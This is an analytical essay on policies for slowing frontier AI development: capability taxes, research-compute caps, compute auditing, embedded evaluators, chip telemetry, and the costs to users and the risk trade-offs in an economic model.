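*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the sponsors' target as machines that humans cannot control. That target is narrower than the test of general ability, which would also cover a model that humans fully control. In November, Casar moved closer to the stated target by naming a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

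The bill's temporary pause applies to development, so it could leave current services running. The permanent ban also covers deployment, so users would lose any existing model that met the definition. Sponsors who want to keep today's AI available could exempt models already in public use, or drop the word "match" from the definition and require performance well beyond that of human experts.

### Taxing the most capable models

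Misjudging a model's capability does less harm under a tax than under a ban, because a model wrongly placed above the threshold becomes more expensive instead of illegal. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a capability-gated tax on deployment, which companies would pay to run powerful models but not weaker ones. The proposal also includes a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the other rules.

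Each policy tool is meant to target the source of a particular harm. Calero thinks catastrophic misuse and loss of control come mostly from more capable models, however few people use them, so the remedy is to slow research. Limiting only training runs would miss most research, since the final run uses only about 10% of research compute. Unemployment depends on how intensively businesses use powerful AI, so a government worried about jobs should target deployment. A moratorium on data centers would affect both research and deployment, including useful and fairly harmless systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

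The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how harm grows. If crossing some level of capability could suddenly cause a catastrophe, a cap is better because it fixes the quantity directly. If harm rises gradually, as job losses probably would, a tax lets the most valuable uses continue and raises money to help people adapt. But companies become willing to pay more as AI grows more valuable, so a fixed tax rate holds them back less each year.

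Unlike most proposals for pacing, the deployment tax deliberately slows diffusion, at least for the strongest models. Calero rejects a flat tax on all AI use partly because it would fall on tools that help workers as well as those that replace them. The capability gate only partly solves this, because a hospital whose doctors consult a powerful model would pay the same rate as a call center that used it to replace its staff. The gate would also need regular revision. As better methods give small, cheap models abilities that only the strongest models used to have, a fixed gate would tax more and more ordinary use, but raising it would exempt models that can still replace the same workers.

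## Can outsiders check how AI companies use their chips?

A chip can serve customers one hour and generate data for the next model the following hour, and nobody outside the data center would notice. A rule that limits research but not serving customers therefore needs auditors who can tell the two apart. To enforce a minimum customer share or a research-compute cap, they have to measure how much compute goes to each use. To enforce a waiting period, they have to know which model did each job and whether the job was research. According to Lifland, auditors must confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company isn't using any others.

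Watching only final training runs would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that they account for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Outsiders are closer to knowing the amount than the division. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the amount for five leading developers from power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures. Such estimates can reveal a large gap in a company's reports, but they don't separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers.

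### Keeping accounts of compute

Larsen and Dean's *verified compute allocation disclosures* are the most detailed plan for measuring how AI companies divide their compute among different uses. As in financial accounting, the company keeps the records and an outside auditor checks them.

The company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For research jobs, it would also include the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that the job started. For jobs that serve customers, it would include the customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange. An auditor could use these records to trace a routine-looking job to the research it supports.

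Because companies use several kinds of chips, they would then convert all chip-hours to one unit, such as the hours an H100 would need. The conversion can change the result greatly. For example, if a company owns equal numbers of old and new chips, the new ones are three times as fast, and all research runs on the new ones, then research takes half of the chip-hours but three quarters of the compute. Some chips are also better suited to inference than to training, so no single ratio is right for every job. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

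AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would separately estimate how much compute sat idle in spare machines, during breakdowns, or in racks not yet in use.

It would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute not counted as capabilities research really went to it, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one report but 91% over four. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeling from the company's own description.

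The last step is the outside audit. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a binding cap would gain by misclassifying research or omitting compute. Misclassification can happen without anyone deciding to lie, if staff keep choosing the more convenient label. Larsen and Dean want legal penalties for false reports. Companies could first put the figures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move them into financial disclosures. Executives liable for the figures would probably examine their own company more closely.

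Customers' privacy limits what an auditor can see. Some customers have agreements that the company will keep no record of their conversations. For them, an auditor could see from the log how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

### How much would a 6% error matter?

Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a result from an actual audit. They published the plan quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They also don't specify in their summary whether the 6% means six percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the research share itself, which are very different amounts.

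Suppose a company reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which is the cap. If the error is six percentage points, the true share could be as high as 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of the share, the true share is at most 15.9%.

The table gives the longest delay each cap could produce, rounded to the nearest half-month, for the earlier example of a company whose total compute doubles every six months.

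| Research cap | No error | Six percentage points too much research | 6% too much research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.5 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 4% | 24 months | 16 months | 23.5 months |
| 1% | 36 months | 19 months | 35.5 months |

A proportional error shortens the delay by about half a month at any cap, which a regulator could easily accept. An error in percentage points shortens it more as the cap gets tighter. Even if a government banned capabilities research altogether, a company that could hide 6% of its compute would be delayed by only about 20 months in this example. If Larsen and Dean mean percentage points, a 15% cap would still be worth having, but governments would need much better auditing before they could rely on a 1% cap.

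### Work that fits both categories

Auditors could see every chip and still disagree about what counts as research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies deciding which activities to count as a key challenge for laws that depend on training compute. Caps on research make that decision harder because the same work can serve both research and other purposes.

The simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that this would be hard to cheat, but they want to allow safety research and outside access, which spreads power and information about what models can do. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research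 than miss real capabilities research. They would not worry much about activities that use little compute.

Safety research often makes models more useful. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it easier to trust, and also makes it a better product and research assistant. Larsen and Dean would count this work toward the cap. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety work, but say that regulators could drop the exemption if it proved too hard to judge. In Gan's economic model, committing to fixed compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

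Efficiency work raises a different problem. If engineers find a way to run a model with half as much compute, the company can cut its prices, but its AI agents can also do twice as much research with the same chips. If regulators count the engineers' work as capabilities research, prices will fall more slowly. If they exempt it, the company gets more research out of the compute it is allowed. Larsen and Dean's definition would put most of this work under the cap. That is probably the right choice for a government whose priority is delay, even though users would wait longer for lower prices.

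The third difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, because a model's attempts at practice problems are inference. The chips do much the same work as for a customer, and the company uses the results to change the model's weights only later. Larsen and Dean log these attempts as internal inference, then classify them by purpose. The type of computation doesn't reveal its purpose, so an auditor needs records of what happens to the model's output.

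### Evaluators with employee-like access

Someone working inside the company can better judge that purpose. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who can follow a model through training, read internal documents and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was seeking this kind of work and so had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

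Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, calling them the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI development. The idea has a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

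In October, Anthropic started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on November 5, is the best indication so far of what outsiders can learn. The study began in August, before Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR's list of the data it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes the training compute used in each area of development, internal models' test scores and the company's forecasts. Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

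The study did find a discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

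That is useful oversight that public data would not have provided. But METR set out to measure how fast research was going, not to audit what share of the chips the research used. Even if METR had done such an audit, Anthropic might have withheld the numbers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute and training as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic's redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of what the evidence showed.

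On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not how OpenAI divides its compute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but is giving less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

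The evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

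The comparison with bank supervisors fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while an AI company can withdraw its evaluators' access. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is evidence against the suspicion that it is too friendly to be useful. But a company that agreed to an assessment when the findings had no consequences might be less cooperative if an unfavorable one could take away its research chips. For a legally binding cap, evaluators would need a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

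### Can sensors tell training from inference?

Rival governments are unlikely to rely on a company's records or on auditors it chose, and would prefer evidence from the chips themselves. A cloud provider, which rents chips to other companies, has a similar problem if the law requires it to report large training runs, because it may not know what its customers are doing.

Training leaves physical traces such as higher energy use, because adjusting a model's weights requires an extra pass through the model that takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging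 from a laptop chip to some of the most powerful data center chips. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering.

Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. They also tested it on kinds of disguise that were new to it.

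| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All jobs together | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, average | 95.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, including some designed by studying the classifier | 92.2% |
| Hardest disguised jobs | 43–87% |

At the bottom of that last range, the classifier gets more than half of cases wrong. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that involved no training. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, it would catch about 99 of them but flag about 300 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. An inspector could use such a tool to decide where to look more closely, but not as proof that somebody broke a rule.

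The method doesn't slow the chips down, and its readings reveal nothing directly about a model's weights, its training data or a customer's questions. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari report that a more detailed monitoring tool makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long while it is running.

However, the results come from machines with at most eight data-center chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The test also assumes that nobody can tamper with the readings. This is more realistic for a cloud provider checking a tenant than for a government checking a rival, because a chip's owner controls the software that reports its readings. Checking the owner would require chips with tamper-resistant hardware.

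An inspector could instead bring their own sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used this kind of sensor to measure the electric current flowing into a single chip. Its 1,610 recordings cover 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 of them involve attempts at disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar approach to an Nvidia H200 to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator has declared. Inspectors would need to show that the method still works across a whole data center before a treaty could depend on it.

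Even a sensor that perfectly distinguished training from inference would suit some rules better than others. MIRI's draft treaty limits training, so its inspectors mostly need to tell the two apart. A cap on research compute would also cover AI agents that write code for the company and models that practice on problems, both of which look like inference on a chip. Sensors could confirm part of a company's reported compute use under such a cap, but someone would still have to check what the inference was for.

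### Equipment that permits only inference

Governments might avoid some of this checking by making certain machines unsuitable for training. When many chips train one model, they must exchange large amounts of data about how its weights should change. Chips that serve customers can work in small groups, which mainly take in questions and send out answers. If only slow connections link the groups, they can still serve customers but will struggle to train a large model together. Inspectors could also tap the fiber-optic cables between groups and sample traffic from cables chosen at random, so the operator can't predict which ones they will read.

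This gets less reliable if researchers find ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on training across scattered sites. It also doesn't show what the chips inside each group are doing. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a machine they trust and check that the answers match. They could also wipe the machines' memory from time to time so that undeclared work doesn't survive between checks.

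The equipment for this isn't ready. In an initial test by Amodo Design, which also supplied the hardware for the H200 measurements, wiping a single rack apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, roughly a hundred times the size of a leading open model. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might solve part of the problem, but inspectors would then have to check any data that passed between the racks and the drives.

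*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that checking only overall figures, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would probably not be enough for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would want to verify individual computing jobs if it feared that the other could gain a strategic advantage by cheating.

More detailed checks require companies to give up more secrets. Power readings reveal little, but to rerun a company's work, inspectors need its model and some of its customers' questions. Rivals most want to steal the model's weights, and the questions may contain medical records or business plans. A sealed machine that both governments trust could rerun the work and report only whether the answers matched the originals. Until engineers can build one that both governments accept, the most thorough inspections would also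 create a new risk of theft.

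## What would users of AI lose if the frontier slowed?

If the frontier slowed, users would lose whatever the delayed models would have done for them. The loss may be small if most people and companies have barely begun to use the models they have, but large if each new model can do paid work that earlier ones could not. Surveys show that most American businesses still don't use AI, while tests on real freelance jobs show how much more new models can do than those from a year earlier.

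### How widely people use existing models

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

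This count gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Use also varies greatly by industry, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI.

Gallup surveys workers instead of firms. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% every day. The daily share was 44% in technology and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. Surveys of workers tend to find more use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18% of firms but about 41% of individuals. The gap presumably exists in part because people use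 AI for work even when their employer hasn't adopted it.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people, most of them executives or senior managers, in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI, so this group is far ahead of the average business in adopting it. Yet only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share reporting AI use across their whole organization had grown from 38% to 44%. About 6% attributed at least a twentieth of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

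In the McKinsey survey, 80% of individual users said AI had made them more productive. Gallup found that 65% of respondents in organizations that had introduced AI reported a positive effect, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. One explanation is that people have fitted AI into their old routines, which their employers have not changed. Nearly three quarters of the most successful users in the McKinsey survey had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the limit is increasingly an organization's ability to absorb change.

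If that is right, users can still gain a lot from existing models. A company that hasn't worked out how to use this year's model will not do much better with next year's, so it would lose little if the frontier slowed while it caught up.

### Why low use doesn't prove that existing models are enough

None of these surveys measures whether the models were good enough for the job. They count a company that gave up on an AI agent because it botched every third task as a non-user, just like a company that never tried one, even though the first company needs a better model. The firms that profit most from AI may also have redesigned their work because AI already suited their business. If so, the same redesign would help other firms less.

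Cost is another reason for low use. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. Among the most successful users, 18% had limited their use of coding agents for this reason, about three times the share among the rest. These companies have already changed how they work, but they need cheaper AI to use more of it.

Businesses sometimes move faster than they expect. The Census figure is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Several stronger models came out in those months, though the survey can't show whether they caused the difference.

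### What newer models made possible

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A professional typically needs about 11.5 hours to complete one.

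When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the full set of projects, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from 6 acceptable jobs to 99.

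Better models explain only part of the gains. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reports that Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models. Developers could have given older models the same help. But two other models that had the reviewing agent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 6.3% and 8.3%. The 41.3% score comes from running Fable 5.2 at high effort, while three other recent models in Anthropic's table scored between 18% and 21%.

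If governments had frozen the frontier in October 2025, clients would probably have gained something from better software around the old models but still lost most of this improvement. A freeze today would start from a much higher level, but clients could still lose a lot, because even the best model fails on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

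### Falling prices

Users also gain when an existing ability gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about two cents in 18 months.

The price of tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies charge) has fallen, but users' bills have not. In McKinsey's report, Michael Chui observes that the number of tokens used has grown even faster than their price has fallen, especially for programming and complex reasoning. People find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, so a slowdown that kept prices up would also hold back use.

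Slowing the frontier without also slowing price cuts is hard, because the methods that make an existing ability cheaper also make stronger models possible with the same compute. Developers often make cheap models by distilling large ones, so if the largest models stop improving, small models will eventually stop gaining from distillation.

Suppose the cost of a given AI ability would otherwise fall 13-fold a year, and a slowdown halved the rate of progress in efficiency, so that the cost fell only 3.6-fold (the square root of 13). After one year users would be paying 3.6 times as much for that ability as they would have without the slowdown, and after two years 13 times as much, though still far less than today. Companies that had to move chips from research to customers might offset some of this loss by cutting prices, because they would need buyers for the extra capacity. But that is mostly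 a one-time gain, whereas better methods keep lowering the cost.

### Does adoption set the pace?

The best-known case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and institutions learning to use those products. They expect this last process to set the pace of economic change and to take decades. In fields such as medicine, the need for safety slows it further.

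Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around electric power. Schneider and Mittelsteadt made a similar argument about AI in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, calling diffusion the real bottleneck. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that electricity did not have a large effect on manufacturing productivity until more than fifty years after the key inventions.

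Advocates of pacing can use this argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that governments should slow the frontier. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

Delaying new models can set users back even when adoption is slow. If companies take up improvements one at a time and have a backlog, they won't miss a model that arrives a year late until they have dealt with everything ahead of it. But if each invention starts its own long process of adoption, one that arrives a year late reaches everybody a year late, however slowly it spreads. AI probably has some of both. A law firm that hasn't yet tried a chatbot has a backlog, while a chemist waiting for a model that can plan a synthesis correctly does not.

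A more serious objection is that AI may need less reorganization as it improves. People had to redesign factories around electric motors. An agent that can do a whole freelance project takes the client's instructions and files and returns finished work, much as a human freelancer would, so the client can go on working as before. If so, adoption has been slow in recent years partly because models were weak, and it should speed up as they improve. Early signs of this have appeared in software, where AI is strongest. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because coding agents could build it in-house.

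Those who side with Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a well-specified freelance project is the easiest sort of work to hand over. Much other work depends on knowing the organization, its people and what happened last year, and Epoch AI's disappointing results with its own tasks are consistent with this. The evidence so far suggests that adoption limits how much the average business gains from AI, while the models' abilities still limit many of the heaviest users. Programmers and researchers would therefore lose something almost as soon as progress slowed, and most other people would feel the loss later.

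### Gan's model of who should pay

The economist Li Gan has estimated how much users lose from such delays. Gan asks whether the chips for additional safety research should be diverted from serving customers or from capabilities research, and compares what users would lose in each case.

The model follows one company through the AI Futures Project's scenario, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of progress is

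speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *F* is how far the company has got, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, *x* is the share of compute in capabilities research and *K* is the company's total compute. The factor φ(*F*) represents how much the company's current model helps with research, and it grows tenfold along the way.

Because of the square root, halving the research share reduces speed at a given point by 29%, not 50%. The company would finish after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without the growth in total compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

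Users benefit from both the quality of the models and the compute available to run them. Gan multiplies the two and takes the square root, so quadrupling compute doubles the benefit to users. Quality rises tenfold by the end.

Risk also has two parts. Some of it builds up with every month spent at a dangerous level of capability, and some comes with each step to a higher level. Knowledge from safety research reduces both. Slower progress gives that knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also means more months of exposure at each dangerous level.

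Suppose the company gives one more percentage point of its compute to safety. If that compute comes from serving customers, they lose some service during the 18 months, but nothing is delayed. If it comes from capabilities research, the reduction in risk is about 25% larger, because safety researchers have more time to work before each new capability level. But capabilities research then finishes 0.11 months (about three days) later, so users wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed up when the research ends.

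The *value of finishing*, Gan's term for what users gain from finishing a month earlier, depends on how many of the released chips can serve them. In the main comparison, customers have 35.2% of compute during the extra safety research. If they get 95% afterward, the value of their service jumps by 64% at the finish, since √(0.95 ÷ 0.352) is 1.64. If they can use only 45%, it jumps by 13%. Taking chips for safety from customers and taking them from capabilities research are equally good when the jump is 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5%. If customers will get more than that after the finish, they lose a lot from delay, so the chips should come from their service. If they will get less, some should come from capabilities research too.

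### From 75% to 51%

In the main results, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Modelled risk of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 75% | None |
| Customers, at a constant rate | 57.7% | None |
| Customers, mostly early | 51.0% | None |
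| Customers and research, mostly early, if customers can't use more than 45% of compute | 50.1% | Half a month |

Early safety research does more good because it protects against everything that comes later. Users also lose less when it is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. Under the best plan that takes compute from customers, safety starts with over a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway through. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

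So in this model a company gets nearly all of the available safety without slowing the frontier, which is a problem for advocates of pacing. But the result depends on safety research being very productive. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured how much an hour of chip time spent on safety research lowers the chance of losing control of AI, so the 51% is a result of the model's assumptions, not a forecast.

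Many other inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% and 40% risks are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumed the 50–5–45 split, the tenfold improvements and the way risk builds up. Gan also assumed that the danger ends at the finish, and used a fixed 12-month limit on delay instead of modeling a rival who might respond. Compute that doubles every six months matches Anthropic's recent spending, but Gan calls that a fast case.

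This result depends heavily on the assumption that the value users get from compute grows with its square root. If the value grows more slowly, say with the fourth root, the threshold rises from 63.5% to 240%. Customers can't have more than 100% of the chips, so in that case capabilities research should always contribute chips. If the value grows faster, with a power of three quarters, the threshold drops to 43% and the chips should come from customers in every case. Short-run data on how buyers respond to token prices suggest that extra compute loses value quickly, which favors taking the chips from research.

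The answer can also depend on how compute is split at the start. If capabilities research uses more than 64% of a company's compute, taking a percentage point from it causes so little delay that research should give up some compute, whatever customers could use later. (This threshold is unrelated to the 63.5% figure, which is a share for customers after the finish.) Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with at least 62% in 2025.

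Gan takes this to mean that Anthropic should free up chips for safety by slowing its capabilities research. That may well be right, but "elsewhere" also includes safety research, everyday internal use and free users, who are as much a part of the spread of AI as paying users. If these three uses take up more than about 9 of the 73 percentage points, the share for capabilities research falls below 64%, and the answer again depends on what customers could use after the finish.

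### Later models or more chips now?

Larsen and Dean's cap would move most of the chips it frees to customers, not to safety. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of what users would gain and lose. Suppose again that the company would finish in 18 months at full speed. If the cap cuts its research share from 64% to 19%, it finishes about seven and a half months later than that. From the first day, its customers have 2.7 times as much compute, which makes their service 64% more valuable. This advantage shrinks as the company's models fall further behind those it would have built without the cap, and it is gone after about 16 months.

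If a company without the cap gives its research chips to customers at month 18, its users gain several times more in the following months than users under the cap gained earlier. If it keeps the chips for itself, users do better under the cap over the whole period. A company whose AI had just overtaken human experts would have strong reasons to use it to build a better one. Anthropic, in the filing that Gan cites, describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Customers may therefore never get those chips, so the prospect of getting them is a weak reason for users to want faster progress.

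The extra compute helps only if people use it. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and companies that ration their coding agents would presumably buy more at a lower price. But the public might not use 2.7 times as much compute, since only one worker in six uses AI every day.

Both Gan's index and this calculation also wrongly treat quality and quantity as interchangeable. A model that can't do a job may still fail with ten times as many attempts. On the Remote Labor Index, extra budget and checking helped, but they did not bring older models anywhere near 41%.

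Slowing the frontier would matter most for medicine. The Institute for Progress warns that it could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. If a drug for a fatal disease arrives a year late, access to existing chatbots won't make up for the delay for patients who die that year. However, the slowdown would delay only discoveries that existing models couldn't make, and some of the chips it freed could be used to pursue discoveries they can make. The institute suggests moving compute and staff to specialized tools like AlphaFold, which would not necessarily make general models stronger. Laboratory work and clinical trials would still take years, and a slower frontier would lengthen them only where a better model would have shortened them.

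How much delay is worth accepting then depends mostly on how dangerous it is to develop AI at full speed. In Gan's scenario, where full speed carries a 75% risk of losing control of AI, even a year's wait for new medicines seems a small loss, because most of the patients would otherwise face a worse threat than their disease. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero would see only the harm done by waiting.

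## Does the spread of AI undermine a slowdown?

A company under a research-compute cap would sell most of the freed computing time to customers, and it could spend the proceeds on more chips. Wider use of AI can also supply training data and help outsiders do their own AI research. It can put models beyond regulators' reach, because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Some of these effects would shorten a slowdown, while others would make it harder to impose one later.

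### Customers pay for research

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's amended share prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI.

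Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue in those six months was about $16 billion, judging by the growth rates in the prospectus. Customers therefore paid more than five times the compute cost of serving them. Some of the difference went to salaries and other expenses, but the rest could pay for research.

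If the cap is a fixed share of compute, this revenue shortens the delay. In the earlier example, a company whose total compute doubled every six months would regain its original research compute about 12.5 months after a 15% cap took effect. If extra sales let it double its compute every five months, it would take about 10.5 months. A cap at a fixed amount of compute, like the one Westover suggests, would not rise with sales.

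Revenue matters less in the short run because investors have already supplied so much money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With no revenue, that would cover its compute bill for more than three and a half years at the third quarter's rate, or for about 16 months if the bill kept growing fourfold a year. Investors expect customers eventually, so a lasting loss of sales would still end that funding. But a government that restricted AI use to cut research funding would hurt users long before it hurt researchers.

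A company is also unlikely to return spare revenue to its shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making automated AI research the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate that research. A company that believes this has a strong reason to spend the money on research unless a rule prevents it.

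The prospectus also discloses about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is some 22 times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers have made no such promise and can leave at any time. Many of these chips will presumably arrive whether or not a government slows research, and Anthropic will need customers to use them. It should find them at present, since Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. But if a slowdown let competitors catch up, customers might leave while Anthropic still had to pay for the compute. Commitments on this scale give the company good reason to spread its existing models and to fight any limit that doesn't bind its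 rivals.

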